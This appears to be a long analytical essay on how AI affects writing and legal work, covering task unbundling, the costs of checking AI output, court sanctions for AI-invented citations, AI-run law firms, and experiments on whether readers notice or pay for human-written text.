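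Chin and colleagues also tested whether demand had moved away from the work people now do with ChatGPT. It had in 43 of 63 categories of work. Categories with heavy ChatGPT use relative to their original share of Upwork postings lost share, and the others gained it. The other 20 categories did not follow this pattern, so substitution explains only part of the change. The findings are limited because budgets are what clients offer, not what freelancers earn, and a category can gain share of a shrinking market. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit from the message that AI makes projects bigger. The unusual combinations of tasks are the most useful result because they show that clients are redesigning jobs, not just removing tasks from them.

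### How the protection can fail

Jobs bundle tasks together because coordinating people who each do a small part of the work takes a lot of time and effort. Coy retells an example that Garicano took to an extreme, of a historian who knows everything about 13 May 1775. Nobody would employ this historian, because he or she would constantly have to consult the experts on 12 May and 14 May. Consulting an AI takes almost no time or effort, which makes much finer divisions of work worthwhile.

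If a model listens to the grants officer's calls with the projects, briefing it may take one hour instead of four. The charity could then separate the writing from the rest of the job, even though the model writes no better than before. Markus' Academy reports that Garicano considers unbundling, not automation, the real threat to workers. In his account, as coordination gets easier, AI takes over more tasks until little of the job remains, more people can do it, and pay collapses.

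A messy job does not protect everyone who has one. Receptionists deal with unpredictable visitors all day, yet Garicano expects kiosks to replace some of them because little of their work is intellectually difficult.

A bundle can also protect one worker at another's expense, as Gans points out. Suppose a senior lawyer costs £150 an hour and a junior £40, and a piece of research takes two hours. It costs £300 if the senior does it. If the junior does it, it costs £195, made up of £80 for the research, £40 for an hour spent reading into the case and £75 for half an hour of the senior's explanations. A senior who already knows the case might direct a model and check its work in a quarter of an hour, for £37.50. The research then moves from the junior's job back to the senior's, which becomes a stronger bundle. Someone who looked only at senior lawyers would see no displacement.

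A job that survives AI may still get worse. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) consider work in which an employer cannot specify effort in a contract and has to pay extra to encourage it. AI makes all work easier, especially work that is only passable. The employer then has to pay more to get better work, and may replace well-paid, demanding jobs with badly paid, undemanding ones, even when the good jobs create more total value.

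These theories help explain why jobs with similar exposure diverge, but they are much less useful for predicting which tasks people will keep. Noahpinion's blog post *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), which found that employers reorganised tasks around chatbots without any detectable effect on earnings or hours. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2%, but only for the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could handle long assignments. Garicano himself thinks good research on which bundles will survive is still missing, according to Markus' Academy.

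Changing tasks also make it harder for employers to decide whom to hire. According to Noahpinion, a company could choose software engineers in 2025 by how well they wrote code, but a year later it had to choose them by how well they checked and maintained code that AI had written. People who are good at one are not always good at the other. The post predicts that companies will respond by hiring more generalists, whose job is to keep finding out what AI does badly and to do that themselves.

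## Checking, responsibility and load-bearing judgement

When AI can do a task, the employer still has to decide whether to pay someone to look for its mistakes. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which may not be obvious to the AI or to anyone outside the situation.

### Prediction and judgement

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates *prediction* (estimating what is likely) from *judgement* (knowing what matters and how much). One of its examples is a doctor deciding on a treatment. Suppose an AI tool puts the chance that a patient has a certain disease at 90%, and the treatment does good worth 10 if the diagnosis is right and harm worth 50 if it is wrong. Treating is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the doctor should treat. If the harm were worth 100, treating would be worth −1 and the doctor should not treat,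 even though the prediction is the same. The harm depends on the patient, since a drug that makes the hands shake matters more to a violinist than to most people.

Agrawal and colleagues call this skill *payoff judgement*. They distinguish it from *opportunity judgement*, which is noticing that something needs doing or could be better. Small differences in opportunity judgement add up. Suppose an editor has an 80% chance of spotting a worthwhile change each time they look over a draft, and stops when they find none. The editor will make 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 improvements on average. A machine with a 72% chance each time, nine-tenths of the editor's, will make only 0.72 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.6.

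To automate a task fully, they argue, an employer has to settle the judgement in advance, through rules or training, and the system then can't adapt it to an unusual case. This makes full automation brittle when the stakes are high. It also leads them to predict that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because the tools increase what a person with good judgement can achieve.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a machine's judgement is fixed and worse than a person's. Current models choose many of their own next steps, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement. The failures in Maloo's tests, where models had all the facts but missed what mattered, suggest that the gap between models and people was still wide in early 2026. If it closes, machines will have the advantage of lower cost.

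### When a person is worth the cost

An employer can compare ways of doing a task by their expected cost:

expected cost = production + checking + (chance of an uncaught error × damage)

Suppose a person charges 100 for a document and makes a serious error 1% of the time. AI produces it for 1 and makes a serious error 10% of the time. A human check costs 30 and catches 80% of these errors, so 2% of the checked AI documents still contain a serious error.

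| Who does the work | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 | Error costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unchecked | 11 | 101 | 2,001 |
| AI, checked by a person | 33 | 51 | 431 |
| A person | 101 | 110 | 300 |

Unchecked AI is cheapest when an error costs less than 375, as with an internal memo. Checked AI is cheapest when an error costs between 375 and 6,900, as with an ordinary contract. Above that, a person is cheapest, as with work where one mistake is ruinous.

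A load-bearing judgement has no such later check, so the middle row is not available. That leaves unchecked AI or a person, and the person becomes cheaper once an error costs more than 1,100. Adding an effective check therefore moves work where an error costs between 1,100 and 6,900 from human authors to AI.

When an uncaught error does 20,000 of damage, checked AI also becomes cheaper than the person if its error rate falls from 10% to below 6.7%, or if checkers catch more than 87% of errors instead of 80%. If checking means redoing the research, it may cost nearly as much as writing the document, and then it is rarely worthwhile.

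The person's advantage at high stakes also assumes that each document gets at most one check. If a colleague checks the person's work and catches 80% of errors, the cost falls from 300 to 170. Two people checking AI's work in turn would bring its cost down to 141, but only if the second catches 80% of the errors the first missed. In practice, the second checker will often miss the same errors as the first because the writing is fluent.

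Automated checkers could change the comparison most. Suppose one costs 1 and catches half of AI's errors. Adding a human check is then worth paying for only when an error costs more than 750, up from 375. Above that level, AI with both checks costs 32 plus 1% of the damage, while a human author costs 100 plus 1% of the damage. AI is cheaper at every level of damage, and people are left with the checking. This result also depends on the two checks catching different errors, because software that finds only what the human checker would have found adds nothing to the human check.

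### Liability, authority and fairness

The calculation so far has assumed that whoever chooses the cheap option also pays for its mistakes, but a client or a stranger may pay instead. According to Markus' Academy, Garicano asks who pays when an AI agent breaches a contract or harms a third party. In Silicon Continent, he argues that people can trust a human manager partly because the manager can be fired or lose their reputation, whereas nobody can sue an AI agent. This is a good reason to want an accountable party, but a weaker reason to want a human to do the work, because companies already answer for products that no single employee made, and insurers cover them.

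Garicano's second argument concerns authority. No contract covers everything, so somebody must decide what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Economists call the rights to settle such matters *residual decision rights*. He thinks their holder must be someone whom others can blame and whose decisions they will accept as legitimate.

The third is procedural fairness. People who can't assess a decision judge the process that led to it. An employee passed over for promotion may never know whether the other candidate was better, but will know whether anyone listened to them. Garicano describes meetings as rituals that serve procedural fairness more than the exchange of information.

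He accepts that AI could in principle gain this standing, but notes that company registries, professional licensing and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build. He doesn't measure how strongly people object to decisions by machines. Some might prefer a machine to a manager they suspect of favouritism, and attitudes can change faster than institutions.

### Invented citations in court

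Law is a useful test of these arguments because courts publish their decisions on lawyers' mistakes and state who must answer for them. Language models sometimes invent court rulings that look real. The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing rulings that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists ten fabricated cases in that matter.

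Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database run by French researcher Damien Charlotin held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by November 2026. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and doesn't consider the total large. Lawyers still account for many of the cases. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

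Penalties have grown since *Mata*. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) puts the cost to one Oregon lawyer at $109,700. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois judge ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing lawyers who had found the fake citations. Such awards give opponents a financial reason to look for errors. A New York judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

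Sanctions make an uncaught error more damaging, so they give lawyers a strong reason to check citations. They give lawyers little reason to go back to writing by hand, because looking up whether a case exists takes minutes.

Some AI output is hard to check. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief in a murder appeal that contained testimony from invented witnesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". To find the mistake, he would have had to compare the summary with the trial record, which was the work he had hoped to avoid.

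A real source may not support the claim attached to it. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes a database of AI failures that included a Nebraska case with two fictitious citations. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's statement that she had not used generative AI for that section, yet listed generative AI as the system involved. The court had never established where the citations came from. The database's published method includes an automated check that must produce an exact quotation, but an exact quotation may not support the conclusion. Charlotin has also built an automated citation checker. Such software should make invented cases rarer, but deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes more legal judgement than confirming that the case exists.

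### Who signs, and what firms delegate

Courts have mostly avoided regulating AI itself. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026) orders replaced differing local rules, some of which required lawyers to disclose AI use. Anyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, now vouches that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The Nebraska Supreme Court took the same approach in December. It struck out a lawyer's fictitious citations and referred her for possible discipline, because her duty to verify did not depend on whether she had used AI.

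English law lets an authorised lawyer delegate any task within litigation to staff without a practising certificate, provided that the lawyer keeps responsibility and provides proper direction and supervision. The Court of Appeal settled this in March 2026 in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026), according to the passage quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026).

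The ruling concerned people, and it is unclear how far it applies to software. Datoo, who runs a legal technology company, asks whether a lawyer still conducts a case if an AI system chooses the next step, writes the pleading and files it after a nominal review. He compares such a lawyer to a fuse, because the lawyer would bear the consequences of a mistake without directing the work.

Firms already delegate much of the drafting, research and document review. Garicano tells Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that a firm could give a model all its past contracts and have it draft and verify new ones. Some firms delegate more. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, whose AI helps businesses recover small debts. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

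Garfield's design reduces several of the numbers in the cost comparison. The system cannot propose case law, which removes the most notorious source of errors. It handles only claims of up to £10,000, which limits the damage a mistake can do, and it takes no step without the client's approval. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. According to Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*, its software applies fixed rules to questions such as visa eligibility and flags matters of credibility or proportionality for a person.

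### One signature, many documents

A rule requiring a signature protects the signatory's job, but not necessarily the jobs of the people who used to write the documents. In the numerical example, writing a document costs 100 and checking it costs 30. If both figures represent the same lawyers' time, three lawyers can check as many documents as ten can write.

All ten would keep their work only if clients ordered 3.3 times as many documents. The cost of each document has fallen from 100 to 31, so if clients receive the whole saving, that would require a demand elasticity of about 1.03. If the firm charges 50 and keeps the rest of the saving, it would require 1.74. Law may have enough unmet need to reach 1.03, since many small businesses never pursue their unpaid invoices, but 1.74 is a lot to expect.

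A firm may need few people. Garfield was a five-employee startup when the SRA authorised it, according to the Law Gazette. Freelancers who now correct AI output instead of writing are in a similar position to the lawyers who check it, but they usually have no licence that makes their approval necessary.

How much one person can genuinely supervise limits how far this can go. The *Mazur* ruling leaves the details to regulators, and Datoo hopes new guidance will explain how much review is enough. One signatory could replace dozens of authors if regulators accepted spot checks, but only a few if they required a lawyer to read every document closely. Senior lawyers have some reason to be cautious, because managing partners can also face consequences when supervision fails. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is your firm or chambers ready?* draws this warning from a 2025 High Court judgment that lists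 costs orders, referral to regulators and committal for contempt among the court's powers.

### Checkers who stop checking

The comparison also assumed that checkers always catch 80% of errors, but people who rarely find a mistake tend to look less carefully. Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts that a doctor with an AI tool will put less effort into the diagnosis, although accuracy still improves. Less careful checking can also outweigh an improvement in the AI. If AI's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but checkers relax and catch only 40% of errors, the share of documents with an uncaught error rises from 2% to 2.4%.

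The economist Susan Athey has studied how firms might design AI systems whose decisions people check. An imperfect system works best with human checkers when it makes bad decisions often enough to keep them alert, according to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*.

Established safeguards have let many errors through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. Errors get through at elite firms too. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 (ComplianceHub, *Legal AI Hallucination Reckoning 2026*, 2026). These cases show that checks fail, but not that checkers have become more careless than they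 were before AI.

Sometimes people sign work they never had a real chance to check. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he received a brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its false citations. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken the rules but sanctioned only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

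Philip Young, Garfield's chief executive, told Thomas that the firm's lawyers rarely need to change what the system produces, and that a human reviewer may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A low correction rate could mean that the system makes few errors, or that reviewers miss them. A firm could find out which by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

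If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, checked AI is the cheapest choice in a much narrower range. With AI's error rate at the original 10%, that range runs from damage of 750 to 1,380, instead of 375 to 6,900. Below it, firms should skip the check, and above it they should pay a person to write the document. Careless checking therefore strengthens the case for human authors where errors do a lot of damage, provided that employers notice the carelessness.

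Employers may also struggle to find people who can check AI's work. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) observe that AI users increasingly answer for work they could not have done themselves. They argue that AI is eroding the entry-level jobs in which people acquire the judgement to supervise it, and propose apprenticeships in which novices use AI under an experienced person's guidance. Their argument is mainly philosophical and does not measure how much skill people lose. But if they are right, experienced checkers will become scarcer and better paid for a time, while the work they check gets riskier.

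### Clients who accept the risk

Some clients will knowingly choose a less reliable service because it costs less. Suppose a solicitor charges £500 to recover a debt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an AI service charges £50 and succeeds 75% of the time. For a debt of £1,000, the client keeps an average of £400 with the solicitor and £700 with the AI service. For a debt of £10,000, the client keeps an average of £8,500 with the solicitor and £7,450 with the AI service. The solicitor gives the better average result for debts above £3,000.

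The actual price gap can be wider. Garfield's services start at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access*. The firm has since reported its first win at trial, for a freelance consultant who was owed £7,000. According to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*, the AI helped prepare the documents and witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case in court. A solicitor lost work if the consultant would otherwise have hired one, but if she would have given up, the case created work for a barrister.

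Other people do without a law firm. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that most of the British court cases with AI errors involve people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. They accept the risk for themselves, but they also make extra work for opponents and judges, who have to search for cases that don't exist. Florida's rule makes such people answer for their own filings, which protects the court without requiring anyone to hire a lawyer.

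Garicano tells Mounk that lawyers have a lot of regulatory protection because the law requires one in many situations. That protection can shrink. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that regulators no longer assume the lawyer is an "irreplaceable human intermediary". But so far no other jurisdiction has followed the SRA in authorising AI-based firms, and both English firms work in narrow areas.

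Accepting a risk also requires knowing about it. The New Mexico lawyer's client was appealing against a life sentence. He would have had to check his brief against the trial record to discover that it contained invented witnesses, and a client who could do that reliably would have less need of a lawyer.

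## Whether customers can tell the difference in quality

Clients buying text often don't know how much worse the cheaper service is, so a writer or translator can do better work than a machine and still lose the job to it. Quality protects a job only if the person's work is better than the machine's, the buyer can see that it is, and the difference is worth the extra cost. Each condition needs its own evidence, because readers who can't tell which of two texts a machine wrote may still prefer one, and readers who prefer one may not pay more for it.

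### When a buyer can judge a text

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a *search good* before paying, as with a slogan that a copywriter shows in the pitch. A buyer can judge an *experience good*, such as a novel, only by using it. With a *credence good*, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after using it. For example, a company that orders a Japanese version of its safety manual but employs nobody who reads Japanese may never learn whether the manual is clear. Expert services are the standard example of credence goods, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets for them as ones in which sellers can exploit what buyers do not know.

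A single text can have qualities of all three kinds. The buyer of an annual report can check its length and spelling immediately and hear later whether investors found it confusing, but will never know whether a better-written report would have attracted more investors.

Readers also usually can't tell whether a person wrote a book, even after reading it, so those who care depend on an honest label. *Contesting fake news* (2025) uses the term *label credence goods* for products with attributes like this, which stay hidden even after consumption.

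### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether the car is bad and the buyer does not.

The same thing could happen with instruction manuals. Suppose a careful manual is worth 1,000 to a buyer and costs 700 to write, while a hasty one made with AI is worth 200 and costs 50. If 70% of manuals are careful, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay up to 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 200 = 760, and careful writers can stay in business. If the number of hasty manuals grows until only half of all manuals are careful, the buyer will pay no more than 600. Careful writers then leave, buyers realise that only hasty manuals remain, and the price falls to 200 at most. Buyers would still pay 700 for a careful manual if they could recognise one.

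In this example the market fails once the careful share drops below 62.5%. Cheap production is enough to cause this, even if no writer gets worse and buyers value a good manual as much as before. Sellers can prevent the collapse with guarantees, samples or a reputation, so the danger is greatest in one-off purchases from strangers. A client who has used the same translator for ten years has little reason to assume her work is only as good as the market average.

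### A rule for the buyer

Even when buyers know which text came from a machine, they may underrate the difference. A simple rule is to hire the person if

s × (Q_person − Q_machine) × V > price gap

Here Q is quality on a scale from 0 to 1, V is what the text would be worth to the buyer at full quality, and s is the share of the quality difference the buyer can see.

Suppose the person's text has a quality of 0.95 and the machine's 0.85, the text is worth 5,000 at full quality, and the person costs 115 more. Hiring the person then adds 0.10 × 5,000 = 500 in value. A buyer who sees the whole difference in quality hires the person and is 385 better off after paying the extra 115. A buyer who sees only a fifth of the difference expects a gain of 100, so they choose the machine and miss out on the 385 without noticing.

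At these prices, the person is worth hiring for any text worth more than 1,150. Buyers who see only a fifth of the difference in quality hire the person only for texts worth more than 5,750, so they mistakenly choose the machine for texts worth between 1,150 and 5,750. A writer could win back some of that work by showing clients the difference they are missing. This would not help below 1,150, where the machine is the right choice even though its text is worse. If the machine's quality rose to 0.93, it would also be the right choice for the 5,000 text, because the person's better writing would add only 100 in value.

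The visible share can also be negative, when the buyer thinks the worse text is the better one.

### What trained writers and general readers prefer

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with that of 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Each writer produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of the excerpt's intended content. They were paid $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

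The researchers then showed readers pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without saying which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style.

In a second round, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from the odds ratios in the paper.

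| Readers | Prompted AI: better written | Prompted AI: closer in style | Fine-tuned AI: better written | Fine-tuned AI: closer in style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 29% | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 51% | 70% | 80% |

With ordinary prompting, the trained writers strongly preferred human prose, while general readers slightly preferred the AI's. For a publisher selling to the general public, hiring a trained writer would therefore have slightly lowered the quality readers perceived. After the AI was fine-tuned, even the trained writers preferred its excerpts, though only narrowly on quality.

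Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to clichés. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained writers marked down those that looked most machine-made, but general readers did not.

General readers' preferences were also much less consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about quality was about 0.1, while the trained writers' was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it. A general reader's choice between two competent passages is nearly random, with a slight bias, so hardly any individual customer could have said with confidence that the writer was worth more.

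Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text, which somebody would still have to turn into a novel. The excerpts were short, and the instructions specified what to write and in what voice, so the experiment did not test whether a model can plan a book or come up with its content. The models were from 2024.

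*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, examined why people chose as they did. It is not an independent replication, because it used the same writers and design, with 131 members of the public as the other judges. By majority verdict on each pair, trained writers preferred the human excerpt to the prompted models' 82.7% of the time, but preferred the AI excerpt 62.2% of the time after fine-tuning. The public preferred the AI excerpt in 56% of pairs with prompted models and 69% with fine-tuned ones.

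The public mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was famous for long sentences. The trained writers gave longer explanations and pointed to particular images, the narrator's point of view and passages that explained too much. If most buyers mainly notice clarity, a writer's other skills have little effect on sales.

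In interviews, 21 of the writers learned which of their favourites were written by AI. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at telling the difference. Another wondered whether they had chosen what was easy to read over what was new. Their reactions suggest that expert judgement is less stable than the 82.7% implies, at least when experts judge a few hundred words at a time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The quiz-takers were self-selected, but their result is close to that of the general readers in the experiment.

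### Who can recognise AI text

Most people are poor at recognizing AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles 50–52% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, reports higher accuracy in one group of studies, ranging from 54% to 78%.

How well people can tell AI writing from human writing depends largely on practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to sort non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by models given the same headlines. The four who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also labeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, and they were nearly as confident as the people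 who did well. The other five regularly used models for writing or editing. They had no training or feedback, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

The skilled readers looked for overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The unskilled ones suspected any unusual word, and took correct grammar as a sign of a human author when it was more often a sign of AI. But there were only five skilled readers, and they were judging models from 2024. One of them caught just 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, and none of those it had rewritten to sound more human.

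An editor who works with AI text every day may therefore spot a machine-written draft when the client who ordered it would not. But recognising that a machine wrote a text is a different skill from judging its quality, as a test of translated novels shows.

### Novels in translation

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations with AI translations of the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. Each opening was about 8,000 words long. Two AI agents drew up guidelines for each book, translated the opening in sections, reviewed each other's work and revised it. Their subscriptions cost $400 for the whole experiment. Fifteen keen readers each read both versions of two openings, then compared them passage by passage at least a day later.

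After reading the whole openings, readers chose to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could easily be chance. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant result. Before comparing the two, they had also rated the human translations higher for smoothness and for acceptability as a published book, so they could see part of the difference without a side-by-side test.

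The AI translations were more uneven, so a customer who sampled a few good pages might miss the weak ones. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages, compared with 12% of the human passages. They complained of run-on sentences and of losing track of who was speaking. But the share of readers' passage preferences that went to the AI ranged from 4% to 88% depending on the book, and people were keen to read on after 54% of the AI readings, compared with 66% of the human ones.

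The readers correctly identified the machine's version in 17 of 30 comparisons, hardly better than guessing. Some relied on dashes, or on a belief that AI avoids swearing. They could perceive some of the difference in quality but could not name its cause. That difference matters more to a translator's income than whether readers can identify the machine's version.

In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers believed the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine's. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love an AI-generated picture also tend to think a person made it. So someone may sincerely say they like only human writing and still buy a good deal of AI text.

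### Disliking the text or disliking the label

To separate reactions to a work from reactions to its origin, researchers keep the work the same and change who they say made it. These experiments have often found that people rate the work lower when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* lists studies that found this for paintings, music and headlines.

The result is different, however, when people have to pay for a story rather than just rate it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew it came from ChatGPT. The story stopped at a tense point, and the researchers asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.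 A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had offered at least that much paid it and read on, so people had no reason to bid more or less than the ending was worth to them.

People who knew about the AI rated the story clearly lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit, but their average bid was only 0.2 cents lower and they offered nearly the same amount of work. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference to that group's bids either. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay extra for human-made creative work. The experiment with real money suggests that such answers reflect people's ideals more than their spending.

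In the buyer's rule, a preference for human authors would be an extra sum, h, on the person's side:

s × (Q_person − Q_machine) × V + h > price gap

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) estimated something close to h in a market for simple computer games. Amateurs designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game between rounds. An AI model also designed games by sending the same agent a single message. Other participants then offered real money to play, averaging 37 cents for the amateurs' games and 47 cents for the AI's. Games by 180 people in creative jobs did better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's.

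Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. That 0.8-cent drop is indistinguishable from zero, and it should have been much larger if buyers valued human design for its own sake. Buyers also could not tell the games apart. They put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's.

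The designers had not expected this. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Freelancers who are equally overconfident may turn down work or refuse to cut a price because they assume clients will notice the difference.

The experiment used games rather than text, and buyers played for about a minute. The human designers also had an AI write the code, so the experiment tested their ideas rather than their craft. That may be more relevant to office work, where people are supposed to contribute ideas and direction once AI does the production.

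The author label seems to affect what people imagine about the work. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed each of 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by Claude. Readers guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write if it was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes if it was labeled as AI-written. The human label raised average ratings only from 4.52 to 4.72 out of 7, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend stories with the AI label, but AI enthusiasts were not.

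These payments were all a few cents, made in private to strangers. A label could matter much more where trust is part of what the client is buying. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use made people trust the work less, even when they had already suspected it. A financial adviser may lose a client who finds out that a chatbot wrote a personal letter, even if the letter was good.

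Customers who see a difference in quality may not pay more for it. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, asked 117 people to rate and bid for texts from four unnamed AI models. They had consistent preferences about style, but did not bid significantly more for the texts they rated as better looking. The study was small and included no human-written texts, but it suggests that buyers may expect good style in any text and not pay extra for it.

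### Suspicion and sales in the book market

Amazon shoppers rarely see a label for AI-generated books. Amazon's publishing service asks authors to declare AI-generated content but, at the time of Dibia's study, did not show customers the answer. Dibia searched 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestsellers in eight categories for suspicions that the books were AI-generated. An AI model classified the reviews, and its classifications matched a hand check on 49 of 50.

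Of these critical reviews, 4.4% alleged that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% in the Generative AI category, where all the accusations concerned three titles, and below 6% in every other category. Some accusers had good evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or pictures of the wrong plants in a gardening guide. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

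Suspicion that AI had written a book did not visibly hurt its sales. Accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the others (lower is better). The book with the most accusations still averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it. But Dibia's sample contains only bestsellers, so it would not include a book that suspicion had kept off the bestseller list.

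Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels from 2023 to 2026, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. A fifth of the novels had more than 25% AI text. These accounted for 12% of sales around their launch and 11% of revenue.

So buyers seem to notice something, even if only through reviews or a weak opening chapter. But that protection is shrinking, as novels with substantial AI text went from almost none of the sample's quarterly sales in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

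Novels in which the software found no AI text also earned less. Their average launch revenue fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, which AI reached last. This resembles Akerlof's story, but it can happen without deception, because more novels are competing for the same readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this *dilution* and acknowledge that their evidence is observational. That evidence also depends on the detector, which would miss much of the text written by a fine-tuned model.

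Writers in a diluted market can recover their income by proving they are human only if readers care enough to pay for human writing, and the experiments with labels give little reason to expect that.

### When the buyer is not the reader

Employers and publishers buy most professional text for other people to read, and they may be better or worse than those readers at noticing differences in quality.

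A literary editor usually notices more than general readers do. An editor with the trained writers' tastes would have rejected most of the prompted AI excerpts that general readers liked. Whether this protects writers depends on what the editor's employer wants. A literary magazine that depends on its reputation among writers will back the editor, but a publisher of cheap romances may reasonably decide that its customers are happy with the AI version and that acting on the editor's objections would cost too much.

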